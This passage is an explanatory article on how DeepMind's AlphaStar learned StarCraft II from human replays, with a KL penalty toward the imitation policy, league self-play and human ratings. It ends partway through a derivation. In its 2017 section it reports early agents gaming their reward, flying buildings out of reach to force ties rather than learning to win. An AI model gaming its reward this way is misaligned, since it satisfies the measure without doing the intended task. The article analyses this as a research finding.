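# Human replays and the KL penalty in AlphaStar's training

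## Background on StarCraft II and the training methods

AlphaStar is a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind, Google's AI company, developed it with help from the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it had reached Grandmaster, the highest rank open to human players, in the full game. AlphaStar first learned to copy human players from recorded games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself. Throughout the second stage, its training penalised it for choosing differently from the human copy, so human games influenced both stages. Later game-playing programs and language models have been trained in the same way, which raises the questions of how much of each system's skill comes from people and how much of its behaviour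 still resembles theirs.

### A game of StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a science-fiction real-time strategy game. In its main competitive form, two players fight on one map. Each picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which differ in their units, buildings and mechanics. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings that produce fighting units, research that improves those units, and the units themselves. A player who loses every building loses the game.

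Most of the strategy is in deciding how to divide the same resources between growth and safety. A new worker gathers back the resources used to make it over the following minutes, while a soldier is useful at once. A player who expands too greedily can therefore lose to an early attack, but one whose early attack fails is left with the weaker economy. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro". DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of an early version, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because it has no single best strategy.

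A player sees enemy units only when they are within sight of the player's own, and has to scout to learn what the opponent is building. The game runs in real time, with the engine advancing about 22 times a second whether or not anyone acts. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues put a typical game at about ten minutes and thousands of actions. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind study of agents that learn only from recorded games, found an average of 11 minutes, or roughly 15,000 engine steps. Players acted on about one step in twelve, which comes to more than a thousand decisions for each side. The result is known only when the game ends, and training represents it as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

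Each of those decisions involves a choice among many possible actions. AlphaStar receives a list of the units it is allowed to see and an overview map, and it outputs a structured action rather than mouse movements. The action specifies several things: what to do (one of several hundred action types), which units should do it, where or to what, and how long to wait before looking again. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that these parts combine into about 10^26 possible actions at each step, compared with 18 in Atari games, a common test for learning programs. The number is so large because the options for each part multiply. Thirty units can form about a billion different groups, and the grid of target locations has 65,536 points.

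The 10^26 figure is specific to AlphaStar's interface. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, counted about 10^8 possible actions in an earlier interface that imitated pointing and clicking on a screen. The 10^26 figure also somewhat overstates the difficulty, since many of the actions differ in ways that hardly matter, such as sending 29 soldiers to a spot instead of 30. And AlphaStar never has to list them all, because it chooses the parts of an action one after another, each depending on those already chosen. Even so, a program that picked actions at random would almost never carry out a sensible plan from beginning to end.

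### Policies and ways of training them

A policy is a function that gives a probability for each possible action in a situation. It is usually written π(a | s), where a is an action and s is the situation, which for AlphaStar means everything it has observed and done since the game began. A neural network computes these probabilities. Two minutes into a game, the policy might give 60% to training another worker, 30% to placing a building and 10% to sending out a scout. The program then picks one action at random according to these probabilities, so it can play the same opening differently from one game to the next.

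Imitation learning, also called supervised learning or behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict what a human did in the same situation. The training data are replays, recorded games from which software can recover every observation and action of a player. If a player in one replay saw enemy aircraft and responded by building anti-air defences, the training procedure feeds the same observations to the network and adjusts it to raise the probability it gives to that response. Over many replays, the policy learns the usual human responses, both good and bad, because the basic procedure ignores who won. Mathieu and colleagues describe the result as a smoothed version of all the players in the data. Such a policy plays competently, but its training does not favour the players' better habits over their worse ones.

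Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy according to a reward. The agent plays a game and receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then makes actions that led to better results than expected more likely, and actions that led to worse results less likely. The expected result comes from a value function, another output of the network, which predicts the result from the current situation. If the agent attacks early in a position where the value function predicted a loss, and wins, it will attack early more often in such positions.

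A single number gives little information about a thousand decisions. If the agent defends well but later loses for some other reason, the loss counts against the defence, at least until enough games have averaged out the accident. A plan that needs fifty correct steps earns no reward for the first forty. This problem is most severe in reinforcement learning from scratch, which starts from random parameters and uses no human games.

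Reinforcement learning also needs opponents. In self-play, these are copies or earlier versions of the agent, so the opposition improves as the agent does. IBM researchers used self-play in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. Its best-known weakness is forgetting. For example, a StarCraft agent might learn to rush, which means attacking very early with whatever it has. Its copies then learn to defend against the rush. A later version may discover that it can beat these cautious defenders by spending everything on its economy. After enough games without a rush, it forgets how to stop one, and the rush works again. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, compares this pattern to a player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, always beating the previous version without making overall progress.

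DeepMind's remedy was the league, a population of agents that train against each other and against frozen past versions. Twelve agents trained in parallel for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. The main agents, one for each race, trained to beat the whole population. The other nine were exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. If a main agent neglects its defence against rushes, an exploiter that specialises in rushing will keep beating it until it learns to defend again.

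### KL divergence

To penalise a policy for moving away from human play, one needs a number for how far it has moved. AlphaStar's designers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the same set of outcomes. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the definition as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

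The divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome x, weighted by p. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The weighting by p makes the order matter. Take a moment in a game with only two possible actions, training a worker or attacking. Let q be a policy copied from humans, which trains a worker with probability 0.9 and attacks with probability 0.1. Let p be the same policy after some reinforcement learning, when it has come to do each half the time. Then

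$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.294+0.805=0.511$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.529-0.161=0.368$$

The gap widens as the human attack becomes rarer. If the copied policy attacks only once in a hundred times, while the new policy attacks half the time, KL(p‖q) rises to 1.61 and KL(q‖p) only to 0.64. If the copied policy never attacks, KL(q‖p) is still only 0.69, but KL(p‖q) is infinite. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, lists this as a property of any case where q gives zero probability to something that p allows. The measure is therefore large with the learning policy in first place when that policy does what humans almost never do, and large with the human policy in first place when the learning policy gives up something that humans do often.

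### Measures of strength

Blizzard rates human players by MMR, short for Match Making Rating, and uses it to pair opponents of similar strength on Battle.net, its online service. The scale runs from about 0 to 7,000, and Blizzard divides it into seven tiers from Bronze to Grandmaster. A rating has meaning only as a prediction about games. In the model that Blizzard supplied to DeepMind, a player with rating r beats a player with rating r′ with probability of about

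$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r'}{568}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. Equal ratings give each player 50%. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger player 57%, and a lead of 568 points gives 84%.

Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, works on the same principle. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used it for games among their own agents, with no human players. For a player with a 400-point lead, the formula they print gives a 73% chance of winning, the normal curve they offer as an approximation to it gives 84%, and the usual chess formula gives 91%. Differences on this scale are therefore a better guide to which agent is stronger than to how often it would win. The zero point also differs between experiments and charts. It is a bot that never acts in the experiments that remove one component of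 AlphaStar at a time, and the game's own "elite" bot in the charts of progress during league training. An Elo of 1,000 can therefore represent quite different levels of skill in the two sets of results, and neither scale converts into MMR.

The bots that come with StarCraft II are an easier way to measure an agent's skill. They follow handwritten rules and have ten levels of difficulty, the top three of which cheat by getting extra resources or seeing things a player should not see. On the scale where the motionless bot has zero, the very easy bot scores 418 and the elite bot 603. DeepMind placed the elite bot at around Gold, the third of the seven human tiers. The bots have the advantage of never changing, but Vinyals and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that their strategies are narrow and easy to exploit. An agent can beat a bot nearly every time by finding a single weakness in its rules,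 so a high win rate against a bot is weaker evidence of skill than a high rating against people.

### AlphaStar's training and its final rating

DeepMind trained one policy for each race to imitate human replays. Before any reinforcement learning, these policies ranked above 84% of human players. Every agent in the league started with the parameters of one of these policies. Reinforcement learning then raised the agents' win rates against the rest of the league, while a KL penalty kept their action probabilities close to those of the imitation policy. After 44 days of training, DeepMind entered the three main agents on Battle.net under anonymous accounts. They reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, which put AlphaStar at Grandmaster level with all three races and above 99.8% of ranked players.

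The comparison group consists of about 90,000 players on the European server who had played enough in the preceding months for Blizzard to rank them. The Protoss agent rated above 99.93% of them, the Terran agent above 99.86% and the Zerg agent above 99.76%. Each rating is based on 30 games, of which the Protoss agent won 25 and the other two won 18 each. By Blizzard's formula, so few games leave a standard error of more than 100 points, so the order of the three races is tentative. The agents' general level is more certain, because when Vinyals and colleagues applied their rating method to the last 200 games of the professional player Dario Wünsch, they got 6,334, against an average of 6,336 from Blizzard. The agents' opponents did not know whom they were facing, however, and the ratings do not measure how AlphaStar would have fared against people who could play it repeatedly to find a weakness.

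## 2017 to January 2019: Learning from scratch gives way to human replays

In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard released software that lets programs play StarCraft II. With the release, Vinyals and colleagues reported results from two standard learning methods, reinforcement learning from scratch and imitation learning, which they tried separately. Neither produced a good player, but they fell short in different ways, and those differences explain much of AlphaStar's later design.

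### Reinforcement learning from scratch in 2017

The agents played Terran against the easiest built-in bot, also Terran, on a single map, and a game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. They acted once every eight engine steps, or about 180 times a minute, roughly the pace of an intermediate player. They learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard algorithm at the time, which uses a value function and updates one network from many games run in parallel, in this case 64. An extra term in the loss favoured policies that spread their probability over many actions, to keep the agents trying new things.

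Vinyals and colleagues compared three network designs. The first came from work on Atari games and compressed the picture of the map into a short list of numbers before choosing an action. The second kept the map's layout through every layer, because many StarCraft actions need a target location. The third added a memory to the second. They trained each design 100 times with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate. Each run lasted 600 million agent steps, which is almost seven years of continuous play at the speed used in human competition.

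No agent learned to win a single game, and what the agents did learn depended on the reward. When training rewarded only the result, the most successful agent, a layout-preserving network without memory, learned to move its Terran buildings, which can fly, out of range. The easy bot could rarely destroy them before time ran out. A tie is worth more than a loss, so training reinforced this tactic even though it brought the agent no closer to winning.

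The other reward was the game's own running score, which adds up a player's unspent resources, research, units and buildings. Mining raises the score and losing units lowers it, while spending leaves it unchanged. An agent therefore gets feedback throughout the game instead of once at the end. Most agents trained this way left their starting workers to mine and built nothing. Oriol Vinyals, the lead author, later explained in an interview that the game sends the first workers to mine automatically, so almost any random early action pulls a worker away from useful work. A larger economy would have earned a higher score, but only after a series of correct steps.

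Narrowing the task did not help much. In one practice scenario, the agents had only the actions they needed to produce marines, the basic Terran infantry. The best trained agent averaged a score of 6, against 138 for a DeepMind game tester. As a control, the best of a set of randomly generated networks averaged 8, so A3C did no better than random search on this task.

The experiment tested off-the-shelf methods. The agents chose an action's type and its target independently, which makes sensible combinations rarer, and they trained against one fixed bot rather than copies of themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a purpose-built system could have learned from scratch with more computing power.

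### Predicting human actions in 2017

For imitation, Vinyals and colleagues used 800,000 ranked games without filtering them by skill. The players ranged from casual to professional and had an average MMR of 3,789. Fewer than 1% of the replays came from players at Masters level, the tier below Grandmaster. Players took 153 actions a minute on average, and 43% of actions only moved the camera.

Each network had two outputs, one predicting the winner and one predicting the player's next action. It made both predictions from a single moment of the game, with no memory of earlier moments and no view of hidden enemy units. It predicted the winner correctly in 64% of cases. Its accuracy was no better than chance in the first two minutes and was 65% by the fifteenth. These results are modest, but even professional commentators, who can see both sides, often pick the wrong winner. A usable prediction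 was also valuable because a learning agent could use it to judge whether its position was improving long before the game ended.

The networks correctly predicted the type of the player's next action about 38% of the time, and the right type was among their top five predictions about 88% of the time. For an untrained network, the figures were 4% and 30%. The 38% looks less impressive compared with the share of actions that were camera movements, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the test also counted moments when the player did nothing.

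Locations were harder to predict. On a screen divided into 4,096 points, the Atari-style network predicted the exact point 1.2% of the time and the layout-preserving network 9.5%. A version that chose the action type first and then a location to suit it, as AlphaStar later did, reached 10.5%.

These accuracies understate what the networks had learned, because a player often has several reasonable actions. When Vinyals and colleagues let the imitation policy play full games, it built armies, and more training replays led to larger armies. With every action in the game available to it, it produced more units than any of the reinforcement learning agents had in the marine-building scenario. Imitation had got the policy past the stage where those agents got stuck. The experiment does not show how strong the policy was, because Vinyals and colleagues measured the units it built and not the games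 it won. They proposed training such a policy further with reinforcement learning on the result of the game.

### The agent of January 2019

DeepMind carried out this plan. The version of AlphaStar it presented in January 2019 played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. Its network first learned from anonymised human games, and DeepMind reported that the resulting supervised agent beat the elite bot in 95% of games.

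In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, a commentary from February 2019, the robotics researcher Alex Irpan was surprised that imitation learning worked at all in such a long game. His notes from DeepMind's presentation put the imitation stage at only three days. He had expected it to fail because of a well-known weakness of imitation learning, which is that errors compound. A small error takes the policy into a situation that human players seldom reached, so its training data has few examples of what to do there. It then makes a larger error, which takes it even further from familiar situations. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is bad, and the expected number of bad decisions grows with the square of the game's length. If a policy makes one error per thousand decisions, this worst case allows about 40 bad moves in a 200-move game of Go. In a StarCraft game of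 1,000 decisions, it allows every decision to be bad.

Irpan guessed that the variety of the replays prevented this. Players of very different skill make many kinds of mistakes and then have to play on, so a large collection of their games contains examples of how to recover. He had noticed something similar in his own work, where robots learned to grasp objects better from data that included some random variation. If he is right, games by mediocre players helped by adding variety as well as more data.

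The supervised agents then became the starting point for a 14-day league, in which a single agent could play the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft. DeepMind gave the agents different objectives to keep their strategies varied. Some had to beat a particular opponent, and others received more reward for using a certain unit. Vinyals gave the example of an agent that scored 1 for a win, or 2 if it won after building at least one disruptor, a Protoss unit that damages whole groups of enemies. DeepMind estimated internally that the supervised agents started at around 3,000 MMR and the best agents ended near 7,000. Agents from this league beat the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 each.

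DeepMind lists "policy distillation" among several techniques used to train the agents. Here it meant that training penalized an agent for departing from the policy trained on human games.

The league's starting point makes it hard to say how much each stage contributed. DeepMind (2019) wrote in October that the league now started only from supervised agents, whereas in January it had also used agents trained in past experiments. Some of the January agents had probably inherited skill from earlier reinforcement learning. If so, the climb from 3,000 to 7,000 took more than 14 days of training.

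### Self-play without human games

In January 2019, David Silver, who worked on both StarCraft projects, answered questions from the public. He said that an early version of the agent, trained entirely by self-play, had beaten the built-in bots using basic strategies. This differs from the explanation the 2017 results might suggest, that DeepMind turned to human replays because learning from scratch had failed.

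Between 2017 and 2019, agents trained from scratch went from winning no games to beating scripted opponents. Silver did not say which difficulty levels the agent beat, how often it won or how long it trained. The bots are easy to exploit, so an agent with quite a low level of skill could have beaten them. It is also unclear which change caused the improvement, because by 2019 DeepMind had replaced the network, the learning algorithm and the interface, and the agent trained against itself instead of against a bot. The new interface gave the agent a list of units instead of only picture-like layers.

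Silver said AlphaStar used human data anyway because human games gave the agent a starting point for exploration and covered many more of the advanced strategies. The distillation cost then kept the agent trying human-like behaviour with some probability throughout training. Silver said this made unlikely strategies much easier to discover than when starting from self-play.

Vinyals and colleagues illustrated the difficulty in their 2019 paper with an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so reinforcement learning will steer it back to ground units. To learn that aircraft can be better, it would have to build them and use them skilfully, over thousands of steps, by chance. A policy copied from people already does both some of the time, so reinforcement learning can compare competent air play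 with competent ground play.

Vinyals also said that human data had so far been the only way to keep agents from being drawn to early attacks, such as sending all the workers to fight at the start of the game. Such attacks are short and simple, and they beat opponents that have not yet learned to defend, so beginners training against each other find them quickly. Even with human data, DeepMind's agents favoured quick rushes with gun turrets or invisible soldiers early in the January league, and they dropped these risky plans only as training went on.

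Neither man claimed that human data was necessary in principle. Asked when a version without imitation would appear, Silver called it an open research question. In a smaller experiment reported in its October 2019 paper, DeepMind measured how well agents did without human data.

### The origins of the distillation cost

Distillation began as a way to compress a large neural network, the "teacher", by training a smaller "student" network to reproduce its outputs. According to Irpan's list of references, the paper DeepMind's January post cited for distillation was *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015), which adapted the method to game-playing agents. The teachers were agents that had learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. Each teacher played its game while the researchers recorded its observations and its estimate of the future score from every action.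 The student then learned from these recordings alone, without any reward.

Rusu and colleagues compared three ways for the student to copy its teacher. It could learn only the teacher's highest-scoring action, the expected scores themselves, or action probabilities computed from those scores. Learning the probabilities, by minimising the KL divergence from teacher to student, gave the best results on all four games in the comparison. In Breakout, the student reached 95% of its teacher's score this way, against 78% when it learned only the highest-scoring action and 34% when it learned the expected scores. When two actions are almost equally good, which one the teacher scores higher is mostly noise, and a student that learns only the highest-scoring action copies that noise. Probabilities also show the student which alternatives were nearly as good. AlphaStar's supervised policy has the same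 advantage over a replay, because it gives a probability for every action the player might have taken, not just the one the player took.

A student that learns only from its teacher's games can accumulate errors, the problem that worried Irpan. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) instead let the student play and trained it to match what the teacher would have done in the situations the student reached. This worked better in their experiments. They also showed, under simplifying assumptions, that the student's shortfall then grows in proportion to the game's length rather than its square. A single network trained this way came close to the level of its specialist teachers on seven of eight Atari games.

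This method needs a teacher that can respond to any situation the student gets into. A policy trained on recorded human games can do this, unlike the recordings themselves, because it gives action probabilities for whatever the agent observes. DeepMind could therefore compare AlphaStar with human play during reinforcement learning, even in positions that no human had reached. The comparison is less reliable in those positions because the supervised policy is extrapolating from different games.

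Both of these methods had imitation as their whole objective. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, another DeepMind paper, combined it with reward. Their loss at training step k is

$$\ell_{\text{kick}}=\ell_{\text{RL}}+\lambda_k\,H(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S),\qquad H(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)=-\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi_S(a\mid s)$$

Here ℓ_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, π_T is the teacher's policy, π_S is the student's, and λ_k is the weight given to the teacher. H is the cross-entropy, which equals KL(π_T‖π_S) plus an amount that depends only on the teacher. In the earlier example of workers and attacks, with the human policy as teacher and the changed policy as student, the cross-entropy of 0.693 is the sum of a KL divergence of 0.368 and a fixed 0.325. Training the student can reduce only the divergence, so minimising the cross-entropy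 is equivalent to minimising the divergence. As in Actor-Mimic, the loss compares the two policies in situations that the student reaches by its own play.

Schmitt and colleagues tested this on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, such as navigating mazes, and scaled the scores so that 100 is human level. The teacher was a small network that had already trained on the tasks, and the student was a larger one.

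| Training | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large network without a teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Large network, teacher's weight fixed at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Large network, weight falling from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| Large network, weight falling from 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Large network, weight adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

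After a billion frames, every student with a teacher was ahead of the network trained without one. With a fixed weight, however, the student levelled off near the teacher's final score and ended more than ten points below that network. The best results came from reducing the weight to zero fairly quickly. A teacher that helps a student early in training can therefore hold it back later.

Teachers helped most where rewards were rare. In one laser-tag task, an agent had to find and tag a single opponent in a maze. Agents without a teacher met the opponent so rarely that they learned nothing. A specialist had learned the same game with three opponents, where tags were more frequent. A student with this specialist among its teachers mastered both versions. The problem is more severe in StarCraft, where the only reward comes at the end of a long game.

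AlphaStar's distillation cost resembles kickstarting more than the two earlier methods because it works alongside the reward. Wojciech Czarnecki worked on both projects. However, AlphaStar's teacher was trained to imitate human players, not by reinforcement learning, and the cost applied throughout training, whereas Schmitt and colleagues wanted the teacher's influence to disappear. AlphaStar rose thousands of points above its supervised policy, although their fixed-weight results might suggest that it would get stuck near that level. They tried only two fixed weights, 1 and 2, and a weaker cost might leave more room for improvement, but DeepMind did not publish AlphaStar's weight in January.

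It did not publish the formula then either, and the word "distillation" is not specific enough to identify it. The following month, Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues pointed out in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) that researchers used the name for many different methods, and that subtle variations could change both an agent's performance and the objective its training optimized. Vinyals and colleagues later described AlphaStar's version as a KL penalty toward the supervised policy.

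### Habits inherited from human players

The agents picked up some habits from the replays that had little to do with winning. Human players click far more than they need to, for example by repeating the same move order several times, and Vinyals said that the agents did this too. They also gave needless orders to workers that were already mining and flicked the camera around in the first minutes of a game. These actions are mostly harmless, so the reward does little to remove them, and a penalty for departing from human behaviour tends to preserve them.

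Silver explained that AlphaStar also initially learned from the replays how long to wait between actions, so it clicked at about the rate of a human player, and reinforcement learning could then shorten or lengthen the waits. In January it looked at the game about every 250 milliseconds on average. It averaged 277 actions a minute in its matches, against 390 for Komincz, and DeepMind attributed the low figure partly to imitation. But DeepMind's rules also limited the agent to 300 actions in any minute, so it is unclear from the average alone how much imitation lowered the rate.

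The resemblance was weaker in battle. A few days after its announcement, DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either professional, and that its actions could be more precise. Vinyals said in the later interview that once self-play begins, there is almost no guarantee that an agent's actions won't become more precise or more frequent. The agents also moved away from human strategy. For example, they built more workers than players thought a base could use. Komincz tried building extra workers in a later exhibition game that he won against AlphaStar, and he called the tactic the first thing he might learn from the program.

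## 2019: Training the supervised agent and measuring its strength

DeepMind repeated the imitation stage for the version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster level, this time using all three races and replays from better players. It also tested the resulting supervised agents against people on Battle.net before any reinforcement learning. Their ratings show how well an agent can play StarCraft through imitation alone.

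### From replays to training examples

Vinyals and colleagues trained the supervised agent on 971,000 replays from game versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6. They used only games by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%, whereas in 2017 they had used games at every level. They trained a separate policy for each race, with the same network design as in the later reinforcement learning. When Mathieu and colleagues retested this kind of agent in 2023, the one-race versions won 82% of games against the strongest built-in bot that does not cheat, compared with 75% for a single network trained on all three races.

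David Choi of DeepMind, one of the paper's lead authors, describes in his 2020 master's thesis how the team regenerated the players' observations and actions from the replays. Each game gives two records, one for each player.

Training skips the many game steps on which a player does nothing. Suppose a player orders a new worker at step 1,000 and sends out a scout at step 1,015. The first training example pairs everything the player had seen up to step 1,000 with the order for a worker and a delay of 15 steps, about two-thirds of a second.

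Mathieu and colleagues applied the same 3,500 threshold to a larger set of replays and got 2.8 million records, each covering one player's side of a game. These contained 3.5 billion observations, or about 1,250 per record. At that rate, AlphaStar's 971,000 games would contain about 2.4 billion human decisions, counting both players.

### Predicting an action one part at a time

Yekun (2019), in *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II*, a set of notes on the paper and its supplement, gives the order in which AlphaStar chooses the parts of an action. The policy first predicts the action type, then the delay, then whether the order should wait until the units have finished their current ones. After that come the units that will carry it out, which the policy picks one at a time up to a maximum of 64, and finally the target. Leaving out the queueing option, the probability of a whole action is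 the product

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi(\text{type}\mid s)\;\pi(\text{delay}\mid s,\text{type})\;\pi(\text{units}\mid s,\text{type},\text{delay})\;\pi(\text{target}\mid s,\text{type},\text{delay},\text{units})$$

During imitation, the network receives the action type that the human chose before it predicts the rest of the action. If the player placed a building but the network gave an attack a higher probability, it is still trained to predict where that building goes. In a live game there is no human choice, so the policy samples an action type from its own probabilities, and an unlikely choice affects every later part of the action.

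How well an agent learned from human games depended heavily on the design of its network. Vinyals and colleagues trained several versions by imitation to play Protoss and measured how often each beat the elite bot. The basic version never won. Adding the prediction of delays raised the win rate to 7%, and adding a pointer network, which selects units directly from the list of those in the game, raised it to 36%. A transformer, which relates the units to one another, brought it to 71%. Finally, placing the information about each unit at its position on the map brought it to 87%.

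### The imitation loss

For each part of an action, the training loss is the KL divergence between the human's choice and the policy's probabilities. A replay records only one choice at each moment. The human distribution h therefore gives probability 1 to the recorded action a* and 0 to everything else. All the terms with probability 0 vanish, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,\pi)=1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a^*\mid s)}=-\ln \pi(a^*\mid s)$$

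Minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing the log-probability of the recorded action. The human distribution has to come first, because the divergence would almost always be infinite in the other order. Mathieu and colleagues write the loss directly as a negative log-probability and compare it to training a language model to predict the next piece of a text.

Take the player who ordered a worker and acted again 15 steps later. Suppose the policy gave probability 0.6 to ordering a worker, 0.2 to a delay of 15 steps and 0.9 to the base that the player used. The loss for this example is

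$$-\ln 0.6-\ln 0.2-\ln 0.9\approx 0.511+1.609+0.105=2.225$$

which is also −ln 0.108, where 0.108 is the probability of the whole action. If training raises the first probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the loss falls to 2.071.

Suppose that 100 players face this situation, and that 70 order a worker while 30 send a scout. A policy that gives these two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.611 on the action type, the lowest possible. A policy that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.693. One that is 99% sure of the worker has a loss of 1.389, because it gives scouting a probability of only 0.01. The loss is therefore lower for a policy that reproduces the proportions of human choices than for one that always makes the most popular choice. No two StarCraft positions are exactly the same, so in practice the network estimates these proportions from similar positions.

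The loss also penalises large network parameters, which reduces the risk that the network memorises particular replays. For most of this training, the policy also received the strategy statistic z, a summary of the player's build order and units.

### Fine-tuning on the best games

After training the agent on the full dataset, Vinyals and colleagues continued training it on a much smaller set of 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This fine-tuning shifted the network's probabilities toward the choices of strong players and raised its win rate against the elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss against Protoss.

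The supervised agent of January 2019 had already beaten this bot in 95% of games, but it could see detailed information across the whole map. The October agent had to move a camera, as people do. In a separate comparison, a supervised agent won 96% of games without the camera restriction and 87% with it, so the restriction lowered the win rate by about as much as fine-tuning raised it.

Mathieu and colleagues tested whether training on expert games alone works best, as one might expect if expert games are better examples. Their agents played all three races, and their opponent was again the strongest bot that does not cheat.

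| Games used for training | One-sided records | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players above 3,500 MMR | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players above 6,000 MMR | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players above 6,000 MMR, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Players above 3,500 MMR, then fine-tuning on wins above 6,200 MMR | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Each row is a single training run, but the differences are large. Expert games helped when the network had already learned the basics from a broad set of players, but there were too few expert games to teach the basics. Mathieu and colleagues also compared AlphaStar's own supervised agents with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised their win rate against the same bot from 82% to 94%, and their Elo from 1,280 to 1,545 on a scale where the bot has 1,000.

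DeepMind fine-tuned the supervised agent only on winning games, so game results influenced it somewhat even before reinforcement learning. This influence was crude because every action in a winning game counted as a good example, including the winner's mistakes.

### Ratings against human players

DeepMind then had the fine-tuned agents play on Battle.net, each with a new, unranked account. Blizzard's system chose their opponents and updated their ratings as it does for human players. Each agent played 30 games. The Terran agent reached 3,947 MMR, the Protoss agent 3,607 and the Zerg agent 3,544. Their average, 3,699, was higher than the ratings of 84% of ranked players.

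A rating based on 30 games is quite uncertain. With the formula Φ(gap/568) and evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 712 points divided by the square root of the number of games. After 30 games it is 130 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 255 points in each direction. The real uncertainty was probably somewhat larger, because a new account may first meet opponents far above or below its level, and one-sided games provide less information about its rating.

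The 63-point gap between Protoss and Zerg is therefore little evidence of a real difference. Terran's 340-point lead over Protoss is nearly twice the standard error of a difference between two races (184 points), which suggests that Terran was stronger at this stage, though Protoss had the highest rating after reinforcement learning. The average over the three races is more reliable, with a standard error of about 75 points and a 95% interval from roughly 3,550 to 3,850.

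In the reporting summary attached to their paper, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that Blizzard and professional players considered 60 games enough to rate a new professional-level player to within 50 points. The simple calculation, however, gives a standard error of 92 points after 60 games, and it would take about 200 games to reduce that to 50. The supervised agents played 30 games.

Even so, the supervised agents were clearly better than the average ranked player and far below Grandmaster. The final agents averaged about 2,350 points higher. Blizzard's formula gives the weaker side almost no chance of winning a game at that gap.

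### The agent compared with the players it copied

Every player in the training data was rated above 3,500, so the agents ended near the bottom of the range they had imitated. The Zerg agent was only 44 points above the threshold. According to the published percentages, the imitated players are the top 22% of the population and the average agent ranks at the top 16%, which would make it stronger than roughly a quarter of the players it had copied. This is only an estimate, because very active players supply more games than others and the two percentages may refer to slightly different populations. The players whose games DeepMind used for fine-tuning were rated more than 2,500 points above the agent.

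The way the policy chooses actions explains part of this gap. A person usually follows one plan, but the policy samples each action from a mixture of what many people might do, so it can start one player's plan and switch to another's. It also sometimes samples low-probability actions, and some of these are blunders.

Agents win more often when they sample actions less randomly. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and values below 1 make a policy favour its likelier actions more. At a temperature of 0.8, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 65%, 28% and 7%. This change alone raised the win rate of Mathieu and colleagues' imitation agent from 84% to 88%, and that of their fine-tuned agent from 90% to 95%. According to Yekun, AlphaStar already used 0.8 to choose action types during games, so its Battle.net ratings probably include some of this benefit.

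### Why errors should have compounded

The formal version of the compounding-error argument, which had led Irpan to expect failure, appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the probability that a policy makes an error in the situations that the expert reaches, and let T be the number of decisions. If each decision can cost at most 1, then

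$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost, π is the imitating policy and π* is the expert. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first error. The other comes from the number of decisions that an error can spoil afterwards.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The probability that the first error comes at decision t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the policy is completely lost from then on, it plays the remaining T−t+1 decisions badly. The expected number of bad decisions is therefore

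$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

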